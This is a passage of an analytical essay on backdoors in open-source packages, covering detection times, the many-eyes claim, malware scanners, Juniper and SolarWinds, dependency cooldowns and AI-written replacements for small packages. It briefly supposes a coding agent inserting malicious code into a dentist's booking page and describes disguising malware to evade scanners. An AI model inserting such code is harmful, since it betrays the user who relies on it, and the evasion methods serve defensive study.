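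An attacker can also protect a backdoor from discovery, which nobody does for an accidental flaw. A maintainer like Tan could reject a rewrite that would have removed the backdoor by chance, or explain away errors that might lead someone to it.

Finding one backdoor also gives investigators a reason to check everything else its author has touched, while an honest mistake reveals much less about where the next will be. Three hours after Freund's message, Delalande (2024) replied on the same mailing list that he hoped recent Linux kernel changes involving the backdoor's author would get extra scrutiny. Cyfirma started with two packages and ended with eleven by following publisher accounts and shared code.

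But that advantage depends on people recognising that the backdoor is deliberate. If it looks like a mistake, a maintainer may fix it and publish an advisory without anyone suspecting whoever wrote the code. The attacker loses that backdoor but can leave others in place. Some of the 1,500 vulnerabilities in the npm study could be backdoors of this kind, and the databases wouldn't show which ones.

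Five or six years is therefore a plausible guess for how long a backdoor goes unnoticed if it looks convincingly like a bug and its owner rarely uses it, but that is much too long for code that steals passwords from every machine it reaches.

### Detection is not removal

Malicious packages sometimes stay on the registry after they are found. Three of the eight packages in the campaign CloudSEK uncovered, including function-flag, were still available from npm on 7 October 2026, a week after Ahmed's report. When Socket reported 67 malicious npm packages from a North Korean campaign, 27 were still live.

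Copies of malicious code can also remain available after the original is removed, as they did on Go's module proxy. The proxy keeps each module version it has served, including malicious ones, so that developers can rebuild a program identically years later even if the original code has disappeared.

To test this, Bae and Yagemann recorded which malicious projects had vanished from GitHub in June 2025, then tried to download the corresponding modules through the proxy in July. Of the 390 modules found by both their GitHub search and their proxy scan, 74 had vanished from GitHub by June, and all 74 were still available through the proxy in July.

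The 74 modules are direct evidence that modules can outlast a takedown. The researchers' figure of at least 99.4% covers many more modules, 1,577 out of 1,586, but it is weaker evidence because they downloaded the modules in July and looked for the projects on GitHub in August. Some projects may have disappeared in between, and the researchers did not systematically check whether the proxy still had the modules afterward. The larger test therefore shows mainly that nearly all of the modules had reached the proxy before the researchers recorded their absence from GitHub.

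Bae and Yagemann first searched GitHub by following the fake accounts that endorsed malicious projects. This found 2,113 projects but missed 1,899 of the 2,289 malicious versions they later identified by scanning the proxy's records. By August, 1,472 of the missed versions had no project left on GitHub to inspect, so an investigator who relied on GitHub then would have greatly underestimated the campaign's size. After the researchers reported their findings, the Go team at Google dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy. It is still unknown how many developers had installed any of them.

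### Does the pattern hold?

If noisy attacks on popular packages are found quickly and other attacks are not, the cases with known dates should fall roughly into line:

| Case | How widely used | When the code acted | Time until public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| axios, 2026 | 101 million downloads a week | During installation | 39 minutes to 2 hours, depending on the source |
| coinbase-wallet-utils, 2026 | 185 downloads in all | During installation | 33 days |
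| xz Utils, 2024 | Nearly all Linux systems, but the bad versions mostly reached pre-release ones | During logins | About a month |
| indexed-btree, 2026 | Millions of downloads | During use | At most 96 days |
| function-flag, 2024–2026 | 37,419 downloads in all | During installation | At most about 27 months |
| Accidental npm vulnerabilities | Varied | No deliberate action | Median 71 months |

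It is easy to label an attack "noisy" just because someone caught it quickly. Whether the code acts during installation is a cruder test, but it doesn't depend on the outcome. By that test, coinbase-wallet-utils and function-flag were as noisy as axios, yet coinbase-wallet-utils lasted for a month and function-flag perhaps for more than two years. So lack of use seems to be enough to delay detection, even when the attack is noisy.

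There is less evidence that quietness alone is enough, since it comes from only two cases. The xz backdoor lasted only a month, though it might have lasted much longer without the slow logins. Indexed-btree lasted up to three months, but its download count may be misleading, because attackers can inflate the count by having a program download their package repeatedly. If most of its millions of downloads were made this way, indexed-btree was just another little-used package.

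Another package, moralis-sdk, fits the pattern badly. It was a near copy of a genuine set of cryptocurrency tools, with an install script that fetched malware, and it had 2.7 million downloads. A package that popular, with an attack that easy to notice, should have been caught within hours, but Cyfirma came across it while following up two packages that had fewer than 500 downloads between them. Either most of its downloads came from automated systems, or a malicious package can reach many developers without any of them reporting it. Counting the projects that depend on the package, or the machines that run it, would help show which explanation is right.

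The table also contains no backdoor that lasted for years in a popular open-source package. Such backdoors may be rare, since planting one can take years, as it did in xz, or some may still be undiscovered. Flaws can go unnoticed for that long in popular code, as the accidental vulnerability in glibc did for more than seven years.

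## Is it the number of people looking that makes detection fast?

Popular packages attract more readers than obscure ones, but also more users, security researchers and automated monitoring. Any of these could explain why registries usually catch hijacks of popular packages within hours. The cause matters because the dentist with the booking page could pay for a scan or an expert's opinion, but couldn't attract as many users as a popular package has.

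### What Raymond claimed

The many-eyes claim comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who was explaining why Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote together over the internet, worked so well. In *Release Early, Release Often*, part of his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, he named the claim Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Its famous wording is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Raymond also stated it more carefully, saying that if enough people test a program and help develop it, they will quickly diagnose almost every problem, and someone will find the fix obvious.

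The people in the careful version not only look at the code but also run each new release and can make changes. Raymond thought they were unusually good at finding bugs because they were a self-selected group who cared enough about the program to learn how it worked and try to fix it. Few of the people who install axios because another package needs it would do the same.

Raymond's explanation depends on the variety of users as well as their number. He wrote that more users find more bugs because "adding more users adds more different ways of ...", and that each co-developer brings slightly different tools and habits. Torvalds added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder than understanding it.

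Raymond's main evidence was that Linux had not collapsed under the weight of undiscovered bugs, as he thought it would have if the law were false. This is a reasonable argument about bugs that make a program fail, but a well-made backdoor leaves the program working, so Linux could have run perfectly for years with several inside.

Publishing code also doesn't mean that anyone reads it. In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2020) distinguishes between code that is available for security evaluation and code that somebody has evaluated. He cites research by GitHub, which found that projects had close to 700 dependencies on average. A developer who read them all would have little time for other work. The same research found that vulnerabilities went undetected for over four years on average.

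### How much should a crowd help?

Suppose each observer independently has the same chance, p, of noticing a backdoor. All n observers miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one notices is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, this chance rises from 0.1% with one observer to about 63% with 1,000.

The model can also describe speed. If each observer has a 0.001 chance of noticing the backdoor on any given day, one observer takes 1,000 days on average, and 1,000 observers take about a day and a half. This is roughly the contrast between months and hours in the registries, but I chose 0.001 for convenience and nobody has measured the actual chance.

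Having more users doesn't reduce the number of victims in the same way. If each infected user has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing, on average 1,000 users are infected by the time somebody does, whether that takes an hour or a year. A package with few users may never infect that many. Even if each of coinbase-wallet-utils' 185 downloads came from a different person, at that rate the chance that any of them would notice is about 17%.

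The model's weak point is its assumption that observers are independent. If each of the 1,000 observers uses one of the same ten tools, and everyone with the same tool gets the same answer, they amount to ten observers. With p still at 0.001, their chance of catching the backdoor falls from 63% to 1%.

Observers can also share a blind spot. Imagine that half of all backdoors are somewhere nobody looks, such as the release archives that hid the trigger in xz, and that each observer has a 0.2% chance of noticing any of the others. The average chance per observer is still 0.1%, but adding observers now helps much less:

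| Observers | Chance of detection if independent | Chance if half of backdoors are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

With the blind spot, 10,000 observers do only as well as 693 independent ones, and a million would do no better. One person who knew to check the archives might be more useful than all of them.

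Observers may also try less hard when they think others are looking. Miksa, a commenter on Schneier's post, wondered whether it was worth checking code that someone more qualified had probably checked already. If a crowd grows from 1,000 to 10,000 and each member becomes a tenth as likely to notice the backdoor, the chance of detection stays at 63%.

### Do more people find more flaws?

Researchers have tested the many-eyes claim on bugs and accidental vulnerabilities rather than backdoors, and their results seem to conflict. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams ran the best-known test in 2009, on the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel (the core of the operating system). Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer, according to the abstract listed by the Rochester Institute of Technology. In 2010 they added the programming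 language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark, and in all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to have a vulnerability as other files.

In Meneely's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* (2011), 44.4% of the Linux files with nine or more developers had a known vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the rest. But the first group was a small part of Linux. Only 9.5% of the vulnerable files had that many developers, which implies that roughly 60 of the 10,454 files studied did.

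This study doesn't show that having more people look at code makes it less safe, because the developers it counted were changing the files and could add flaws as well as find them. The vulnerable Linux files had also been changed more often than the others, an average of 14.2 times against 4.0, and code that changes a lot tends to have more problems whoever is working on it. Important or complicated files probably have both more developers and more flaws.

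The study also counts only vulnerabilities that somebody found, which is why Meneely called the other files "neutral" rather than safe. If the many-eyes claim is right and more people working on a file means more people noticing its flaws, the busiest files would have the most known vulnerabilities even if they were no worse than the others.

A 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, came closer to testing the effect of having more people read the code. Meneely and seven colleagues analysed 159,254 code reviews, in which developers examine someone else's change, and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. According to RIT's list, files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities.

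The result about the number of reviewers may just mean that teams assign more of them to risky changes. The result about experience is harder to explain this way, because teams would presumably send their security experts to risky files too, which should make the experts' files look worse. That result suggests that reviewers' experience matters more than their number, at least for flaws of this kind.

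Amit and Feitelson (2020), in *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric*, found contrary evidence. They estimated what share of the changes to a project were bug fixes, then compared popular projects with less popular ones from the same organisation, measuring popularity by GitHub stars. In all six organisations, the share was 12% to 44% higher for the popular projects. For Apache, it was 37% against 26%. Amit and Feitelson thought organisations were unlikely to write their most important software worst, so they concluded that large communities were finding more of the bugs.

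The comparison included only 38 popular projects, and Angular and Kubernetes contributed three each. The paper also treats a high share of bug fixes as a sign of good detection here, though elsewhere it treats it as a sign of low-quality code. Meneely and Williams faced the same choice and mostly treated more known vulnerabilities as a sign of worse code. The number of flaws found depends on how many exist and what share of them people notice, and neither study can measure the two separately.

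Amit and Feitelson get somewhat closer to an answer by looking at projects that lost their core developers. The share of bug fixes fell by five percentage points, although losing the people who knew the code best is unlikely to have improved it. They think bug detection got worse, but the remaining developers may instead have known about the bugs and been unable to fix them.

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, are a more direct test because the participants are deliberately looking for them. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 programmes on HackerOne. Each participant could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a programme, so finding more took more people. This supports Raymond's idea that people with different skills find different bugs.

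The number of bugs found grew faster than the number of researchers. The simple model predicts the opposite, since extra researchers should increasingly find bugs that others have already found. Programmes with many researchers probably differ in other ways, such as having more software to search or paying better, so I wouldn't take this as evidence that crowds become more efficient as they grow.

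The rate of discovery also fell over time, roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, so a programme that has run ten times as long produces bugs about 40% as fast. This was partly because the remaining bugs were harder to find and partly because researchers moved on to newer programmes. Challet and Le Du, in *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of users, programmers and a maintainer. The number of bugs fell quickly at first and then slowly, because most of those left were hard to find, as a carefully hidden backdoor would be from the start.

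These studies make it likely that more people find more flaws when they are searching, know what to look for and differ from one another. They give little reason to think that a popular package is safe from backdoors because thousands of programmers could read it.

### What scanners can do

A scanner can check every new release, even if the package has no users, and many companies and researchers now run scanners on the public registries. But because nearly all releases are harmless, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. According to *One Detector Fits All*, by Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, PyPI introduced its own malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later for this reason.

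Montaruli and colleagues, from the software company SAP, the French research institute EURECOM and the security company Endor Labs, built a scanner with adjustable strictness to suit different users. For PyPI, they set it to flag about 0.1% of harmless packages. Over 37 days, it checked 91,949 packages and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, with 2.18 false alarms. A reviewer would therefore have had fewer than five alerts a day to check, and more than half would have been real. If the scanner had flagged 10% of harmless packages, it would have raised about 250 false alarms a day.

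A company can use the more sensitive setting because it has fewer packages to check. When the same researchers monitored 1,596 packages that a multinational software company used, the scanner, set to allow a 10% false-alarm rate, produced only 1.24 false alarms a day.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MALGUARD*, tested another scanner on 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over five weeks from December 2024. It found 113 malicious packages that nobody had reported, about three a day, and PyPI removed 109 of them. Both studies show that one machine can find malicious packages as fast as a great many human readers could, but neither can show how many its scanner missed.

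Tests on known malware suggest the number could be large. Gao and colleagues trained several detectors on packages from 2021 and 2022, then tried them on newer ones. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, caught 80% of malicious packages from the earlier period but only 53% of those from 2024. Three similar methods caught 51% to 57% of the 2024 packages.

If those four detectors made independent mistakes, running all of them would catch about 95% of the 2024 packages. But they were trained on the same older examples and looked for the same features, so they probably missed many of the same packages. This is the shared blind spot from the model, and adding a fifth detector of the same type would do little to reduce it.

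Attackers can also look for detectors' blind spots. Montaruli and colleagues disguised malicious packages by changing how the code was written without changing what it did, for example by splitting a suspicious command into pieces that the program later joined. Their disguises got past several leading detectors 87% of the time. Training their own scanner on disguised packages made it 2.5 times as robust, but the retrained scanner missed two undisguised malicious packages that the earlier version had caught.

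Many little-used packages are caught as quickly as popular ones. *IntelliRadar* recorded thousands of malicious npm packages on the day of their release. But function-flag and coinbase-wallet-utils, which were also little used, lasted much longer, which suggests that scanners don't fully explain fast detection. The most plausible explanation is that scanners catch a large share of malicious packages almost immediately, whoever uses them, and the rest remain until a person notices something. The number of users would matter mainly for the packages that scanners miss. It may also matter because security companies investigate alerts about popular packages first.

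### Juniper and SolarWinds

Two backdoors in proprietary software offer a rough test of whether having many users can make up for having few people reading the source code. Many organisations ran the software, but only its maker could easily read the code.

Juniper announced on 17 December 2015 that an internal review had found unauthorised code in the operating system of its firewalls. Part of this code changed the encryption and had been present since releases in 2012, more than three years earlier. H. D. Moore of the security company Rapid7 traced another part, a fixed password, to a release in late 2013, about two years before the announcement.

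I'm less sure than Lohn that a casual reader would have spotted the password, because whoever chose it made it look like the debugging messages elsewhere in the code. But after Juniper revealed that there was a backdoor, the Dutch security company Fox-IT said it needed only six hours to find the password, without access to the source code. Thousands of firewall owners had failed to notice it in two years, so knowing that a backdoor existed, and roughly where, helped more than having so many users.

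SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. According to the company's timeline, customers could first download an update containing the backdoor on 26 March 2020. The security company FireEye disclosed it on 13 December, after investigating a break-in at its own network. Detection therefore took 262 days, even though SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

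Most of those customers had little chance of noticing. The backdoor waited for up to two weeks before doing anything, and it disguised its communications as normal Orion traffic. The attackers used it to go further into only a small number of networks. In February 2021, the White House put the count at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The number of customers with a realistic chance of spotting suspicious behaviour was therefore closer to 100 than to 18,000.

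Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed unusual traffic from its Orion server in May 2020, months before the backdoor was discovered. Investigators contacted SolarWinds, but its engineers couldn't find the cause. Torvalds's distinction between finding a problem and understanding it applies here, although in this case understanding was harder. Even when one of many users notices a symptom, it can take months to work out what is causing it.

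These two proprietary cases show that having thousands of users is not enough to expose a backdoor that causes no noticeable problems. Comparing them with xz, which anyone could read and which lasted about a month, does not show that open code is safer. Freund found the xz backdoor through slow logins, not by reading the code for flaws. Publishing Orion's source code would not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the attackers inserted it while the company's servers were building the program. Only Juniper's backdoors were in the code that readers would have seen.

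### Who finds backdoors?

The cases for which the finder is known include backdoors in the strict sense and other malicious code:

| Case | Who found it | How |
|---|---|---|
| xz Utils | An engineer using a pre-release system | Investigated slow logins |
| LiteLLM | An engineer whose laptop had installed it | Investigated a crash |
| axios | Staff at several security companies | Monitored releases and customers' machines |
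| PyGuard's 219 PyPI packages | Researchers with a scanner | Searched the registry |
| faster_log | A security researcher | Reported it to crates.io |
| coinbase-wallet-utils | Analysts at Cyfirma | Investigated a campaign |
| function-flag | Analysts at CloudSEK | Connected packages from one publisher |
| Juniper firewalls | Juniper's own staff | Reviewed the code |
| SolarWinds Orion | A security company that was also a customer | Investigated a break-in |

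Security professionals or researchers found most of the cases in the table. The exceptions are xz and LiteLLM, where engineers doing something else noticed the attackers' mistakes. Both engineers could also investigate what they saw, whereas a dentist whose booking page became half a second slower would probably blame the internet connection.

None of the finders was a volunteer who came across a backdoor while reading public code out of curiosity. The table may be missing such cases, because it includes only those that somebody wrote about in detail, and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise what they find. A maintainer who rejects a suspicious change before release also prevents a backdoor, but leaves no detection time to study.

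An April 2026 post on the blog Open Source Security goes further and argues that almost nobody was reading open-source code. Its author points out that people using AI models now find vulnerabilities in projects large and small, which should have been found earlier if many people were reading the code. I think this overstates the case, because vulnerabilities are hard for people to recognise, as the author admits, and readers may have looked and missed them.

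The same post suggests that open-source code was often good because programmers worried that someone might look. The same worry could affect attackers. In both xz and axios, the attackers kept an essential part of the attack out of the public code on GitHub, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they had been certain nobody would read it. Potential readers may therefore make some attacks harder without catching any, though they may also push attackers towards places where fewer people look. Someone attacking the dentist's three hundred lines would have much less reason to hide part of the attack elsewhere.

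## Why does waiting protect users of shared code but not of single-use code?

People who install shared packages can often avoid backdoors without finding them themselves, by waiting until others have had time to examine each new version. A cooldown enforces this wait. The package manager, or a tool that proposes updates, ignores every new version until it has been public for a set time, usually one to seven days.

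### How a cooldown works

Suppose the dental practice's server had a three-day cooldown and rebuilt the booking page at 01:00 on 31 March 2026, 39 minutes after attackers published the malicious version of axios. The package manager would have skipped versions less than three days old and installed the newest acceptable version left, which was clean. Other people noticed the attack and contacted npm, which removed the malicious version at 03:15. The cooldown would have blocked that version until 3 April, so the practice would have been protected without anyone there needing to know about the attack.

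More generally, if a registry removes a malicious version R days after publication, a user with a cooldown of C days can receive it only between day C and day R, and never receives it if C is longer than R. Coinbase-wallet-utils went unreported for 33 days, so a seven-day cooldown would still have left its users exposed for at least 26 days.

The cooldown is counted separately for each version, so attackers can't get around it by publishing a harmless version first. The axios attackers apparently published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js first, but a three-day cooldown would still have delayed the malicious version by the full three days.

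### How many attacks would it have stopped?

The programmer William Woodruff made the best-known case for cooldowns in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025). Of the ten prominent supply-chain attacks he examined from 2024 and 2025, eight were detected less than a week after they began. By his count, a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one. The ten included xz, which lasted about a month and so must be the exception. Woodruff estimated that cooldowns would reduce exposure by 80–90%, according to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026).

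Santos-Grueiro tested the idea on the 41 malicious releases in his sample of hijacks, by checking which ones would have outlasted a cooldown of a given length:

| Cooldown | Releases kept out, of 41 | Attacks kept out completely, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 10 |
| 7 days | 40 | 11 |
| 30 days | 40 | 11 |
| 365 days | 40 | 11 |

A year-long cooldown does no better than a week-long one because the one remaining release has no known removal time. The other 40 were removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day cooldown would have stopped as many as a week-long one. A one-day cooldown might have stopped more than 36, since many of the removal times are upper bounds.

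Both samples consist of well-documented attacks, mostly on popular packages, where people catch attacks quickly. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* covers a wider range, with 21 widely reported incidents. A seven-day delay would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in two, and done little about the other eight. A cooldown on packages could not have stopped five of those eight, which include the SolarWinds backdoor and an accidental vulnerability. Excluding those five, the delay would have blocked 11 of 16 incidents.

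Waiting three days would have blocked at least eight of the 11. The malicious PyTorch dependency lasted five days, so it would have got through, and the survey's figures for two others are too rough to tell.

All these results come from replaying old attacks against a hypothetical user who waits, not from comparing infections among real users with and without cooldowns. They depend on the assumption that everyone else, including the attacker, would have behaved the same way.

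### From option to default

Cooldowns began as protection against unreliable updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 because npm let developers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, which could break programs that had already adopted it. Security later became the main reason for cooldowns. Willison lists seven package managers for JavaScript and Python that added or extended a cooldown option between September 2025 and February 2026.

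Most users never change such options, so the defaults matter more. The JavaScript package manager pnpm made a one-day cooldown the default in version 11, whose release candidate InfoQ (2026) covered in April. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that 24 hours will "most likely" be enough because people usually detect malware quickly.

But Santos-Grueiro points out that under this default, pnpm installs a newer version anyway if no acceptable version is old enough. It would still hold back a hijacked version of axios, because older versions exist, but it would install a planted package on its first day, because that package has no older version. If users set the cooldown themselves, it is strict, and pnpm refuses the package.

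In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default in Dependabot, its tool for keeping dependencies up to date (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Dependabot now waits three days after a new version of a dependency appears before opening a pull request, a proposed code change that someone can review before merging. Updates that fix a known vulnerability are exempt from the wait.

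Before that, few projects had chosen to wait. Among the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, Tanaka and colleagues found 1,462 active ones with a working Dependabot configuration. By 30 April 2026, 135 of these (9%) had set a cooldown, most often seven days. None had removed it entirely. The largest monthly increases in adoption came in March and April, around the time of the axios attack, though the study can't show that the attack caused them.

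At least 43 of the 135 added a cooldown because a program that checks configuration files warned them it was missing. Less famous projects may have been even less likely to set one. The new default will have changed these numbers a lot, but the study ended too early to show how many projects have kept it.

A cooldown in one tool also doesn't cover the others. Dependabot's applies only to its own pull requests, so a developer or coding agent can still install a ten-minute-old version from the command line. Callum McMahon's computer received the malicious version of LiteLLM six minutes after its release, through a plugin in his code editor.

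### Does waiting just make other people the victims?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (April 2026), Cal Paterson objected that people who wait are using everyone else as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". They stay safe because somebody less careful gets hacked first. He thought waiting was reasonable for an individual but indefensible as a standard for everyone.

Woodruff replied that people who wait rely mainly on security companies, which scan new packages and have a financial reason to find malware before their competitors. If that is right, cooldowns would keep working even if everybody used them, because scanners can detect malware without anyone being infected. In the forum thread that carlana started about Paterson's essay, Woodruff said that scanning companies had detected the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, and that the infections weren't needed to find them in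 time.

The LiteLLM attack gives Woodruff's argument little support, because McMahon, a victim, seems to have found it before any scanner did, though a scanner might have caught it soon afterwards. The arrayref attack supports the argument better, since a commercial scanner flagged the planted dependency within 15 minutes of the first report.

Paterson is right about attacks that scanners miss. For example, an attack might be detectable only by its victims, with one in 1,000 infected users noticing something wrong. If everybody updates immediately and it takes five hours to infect 1,000 people, the alarm comes after about five hours. If 90% of users have a three-day cooldown, infections build up at a tenth of the speed and the alarm comes after about 50 hours. The people who waited are safe, but about 1,000 of those who didn't wait are still infected.

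If 99% of people wait, infections among the other 1% would take 500 hours to reach 1,000. The cooldown ends after 72 hours, when fewer than 150 people are infected and probably nobody has raised an alarm. The people who waited then start installing the malicious version, and they become most of the victims. In this example, a three-day cooldown stops protecting its users once about 93% of people use one.

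For attacks of this kind, a cooldown changes who the victims are but not how many there are. When scanners catch an attack on their own, a cooldown does reduce the number of victims, and the number falls further as more people wait. Nobody has measured how many attacks are of each kind, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit would remain if everyone waited. Woodruff doubts that everyone ever will, because some people always want the newest version.

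Paterson instead proposes an upload queue, in which the registry would hold every new release for a few days before anyone could install it normally. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release in the meantime. The queue would also protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. Debian similarly waits 2 to 10 days before moving a new package into its testing version.

Paterson suggests that the registry could notify maintainers when a release enters the queue, so they could stop any they hadn't made. The axios attackers had changed the email address on the stolen account, as Santos-Grueiro records, so a notice sent to that address would have gone to them. But a notice to the other maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, might have ended the attack before it infected anyone.

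Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better in principle. But registries would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip it, and he thinks they lack the staff and organisation to do that soon.

### What if the attacker waits too?

An attacker could write code that does nothing until the cooldown is over. Socket reports that some critics dismiss cooldowns as "security theater" for this reason. GitHub concedes part of the point in *The case for a cooldown*, which lists dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers and compromised build systems among the attacks that a cooldown does little to stop.

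Waiting is riskier for some attackers than for others. When someone publishes a release from a stolen account, the real maintainer may notice it within hours, even if the code hasn't done anything yet. Scanners can also examine dormant code, so a hijacker who waits a week risks being caught before the attack starts. An attacker like Jia Tan, who was the maintainer, could have waited almost indefinitely.

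So if cooldowns become universal, some attackers will probably move from hijacking accounts to planting packages or becoming maintainers. Those methods can be slower or harder, so there may be fewer attacks, but a larger share of them would take months to find.

### Do security fixes arrive too late?

A new version may contain a backdoor, but it may also repair a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. Dependabot therefore exempts updates from the waiting period if they fix a vulnerability listed in a public advisory. However, Robinson and colleagues found that most fixes on npm come out before the advisory does, so many will look like ordinary updates and have to wait.

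One commenter on Brockmeier's article argued that this delay has become more dangerous, because an attacker can use a language model to work out what a fix repairs and quickly write an attack on everyone who hasn't updated. Another replied that attackers can't reach every site at once, so a week's delay is an acceptable risk for many sites, though not for valuable targets.

Three days is also short compared with the time most projects already take to update. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how quickly Java projects adopted releases that fixed vulnerabilities. The median was 10.4 days where Dependabot proposed every new version. It rose to 73.2 days where Dependabot was known to propose only security updates, partly because it had to wait for an advisory.

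The first figure comes from only 142 cases, and projects that ask for every update may be more diligent in other ways. Still, adding three days to their 10.4 days would leave them much faster than the others. A project that accepts routine updates after a cooldown will probably get most fixes sooner than one that acts only on advisories.

Attackers could also exploit the exemption by reporting an invented vulnerability and presenting their malicious release as the fix. Commenters on Brockmeier's article disagreed about how serious this risk is. One pointed out that anybody can get a vulnerability listed, and another that a listing attracts the attention an attacker wants to avoid. None of the attackers in the cases above is known to have tried this.

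### Waiting with nobody else looking

Suppose the dentist applies a seven-day cooldown to the agent's three hundred lines of code, keeping the page offline for a week after the agent finishes. During that week, no security company scans the code, no stranger installs it, and no other engineer wonders why it is slow. In the earlier model of n observers, there are no other observers here, so the chance that one of them raises the alarm is zero whether the dentist waits a week or a year.

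Waiting is also more inconvenient with single-use code. While a new version of axios is in its cooldown, the practice can keep using the old one, which usually works just as well. A newly written booking page has no old version, so patients can't book online until the week is over.

The delay is useful only if the dentist uses it to check the code. The practice could run the page on a test server with invented patients, record every outside address it contacts, and pay someone to read the code. If this took two days, the other five days would help only if the page kept running and somebody kept watching it. Even then, watching it would miss a backdoor set to start on the tenth day.

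A large organisation has another option, because it can have many users of the same single-use code. A hospital group with 40 clinics could install a new booking system in one clinic and wait a month before installing it in the rest. The first clinic would take the early risk, like the people who install a new version of axios on the first day. If someone was monitoring that clinic's computers, they would notice a backdoor that crashed them or sent data to a strange address. Waiting would help much less against a quiet backdoor, as SolarWinds customers found.

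The dentist might still learn of a problem with the coding agent, because many other people use it. If the agent's maker announced that it had been inserting malicious code, and the dentist's page was still offline, the page would have done no harm. But such a warning would come from people examining other programs the agent had written, so it would help only if the problem affected more than this one page.

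If scanners miss a shared package and few people install it, waiting protects its users little more than it protects users of code with a single owner. A seven-day cooldown would not have kept out function-flag or coinbase-wallet-utils, although both were on a public registry.

A cooldown works for the packages under the booking page as it does for everyone else, but the dentist's own code can undermine it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration in which SafeDep researchers wrote a harmless Python script that listed a dependency without specifying a version. When somebody reviewed the script, the package was harmless or didn't exist yet. An attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it the next time it ran, without any change to the lines the reviewer had approved.

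A cooldown would only delay this attack, since the attacker can plant a package that nobody else uses and wait a week. A lockfile prevents it, as long as the reviewer has checked the recorded version and refuses any dependency that doesn't exist yet. Someone at the practice, or an agent working for it, must then update the lockfile whenever a real security fix comes out.

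## How could a backdoor get into code written for one user?

Attackers have fewer ways to reach the dentist's three hundred lines of code than to reach a popular package, and less to gain. The axios attackers needed one maintainer's account, and the versions they published from it could reach anyone who installed the newest release. Nobody outside the practice installs the dentist's code, so there is no public account to steal and no update that would spread an attack. The axios attackers spent about two weeks deceiving the maintainer, and the same effort against one dental practice would have got them a single server.

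Slow detection does less harm if attacks are rare. The number of backdoors active at any moment is roughly the number planted per day multiplied by the average number of days they last. If single-use programs received a tenth as many backdoors as packages did, and each lasted ten times as long, the same number would be active in both. Nobody has measured either figure for single-use code, so its users might be safer overall even if they rarely catch a backdoor.

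### The case for replacing small packages

Some developers now have AI write small functions that they would once have installed as packages. Ronacher (2025), in *Build It Yourself*, gave the example of terminal_size, a Rust package that finds the dimensions of a text window. The package had gone through 26 releases and brought in three or four other packages, while a version he had kept in a ten-year-old project still worked without an update. He wrote that it was now faster to have an AI tool "whip up a dependency free implementation" of such a function than to start figuring out a package.

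Each new release of a package is also an opportunity for a hijacker. *Every dependency you add is a supply chain attack waiting to happen* (2026) concedes that its title is inaccurate, because the danger comes from "every dependency you update". Developers may check a package carefully when they first choose it, then accept later versions with little review. The essay argues for using fewer packages, not for generating code, but its point about updates favours the dentist's three hundred lines, which change only when somebody at the practice changes them.

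Lawson (2025), in *The fate of “small” open source*, made this case about his own small package, blob-util, which has more than 5 million downloads a week. He expected most developers to generate its functions rather than take on "an extra dependency, with unknown performance, maintenance, and supply-chain risks", and concluded that the era of small, low-value libraries was over. Willison summed up the security argument as "Why take on additional supply chain risks adding another dependency" when a language model can write the few functions needed. According to the newsletter *Andrej Karpathy Warns of "Software Horror" After Massive Python Supply Chain Attack*, Karpathy suggested after the LiteLLM attack that developers use language models to "yoink" simple functions out of packages.

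In *Does that dependency spark joy?*, the developer of Buttondown, an email newsletter service, describes replacing half a dozen or more packages with smaller, purpose-built ones. He also hopes to remove the axios package, but still has 39 places in the code to change. His reasons were mostly that old packages decay and new colleagues have to learn them. He also finds it easier than ever to build 60% of a tool, which is enough if you know which parts you need.

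In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) measured what such replacements save. With AI help, they built 44 Python modules, most of which imitate popular packages using only the functions that come with Python. The median module took up 31 KB, compared with 700 KB for the original. Together, the modules removed the need for 88 further packages maintained by 128 PyPI accounts, and an attacker might have stolen any of those accounts. About two thirds of the modules took no more than twice as long to run as the originals, and many were faster, but the one for PNG images was 7 to 45 times slower.

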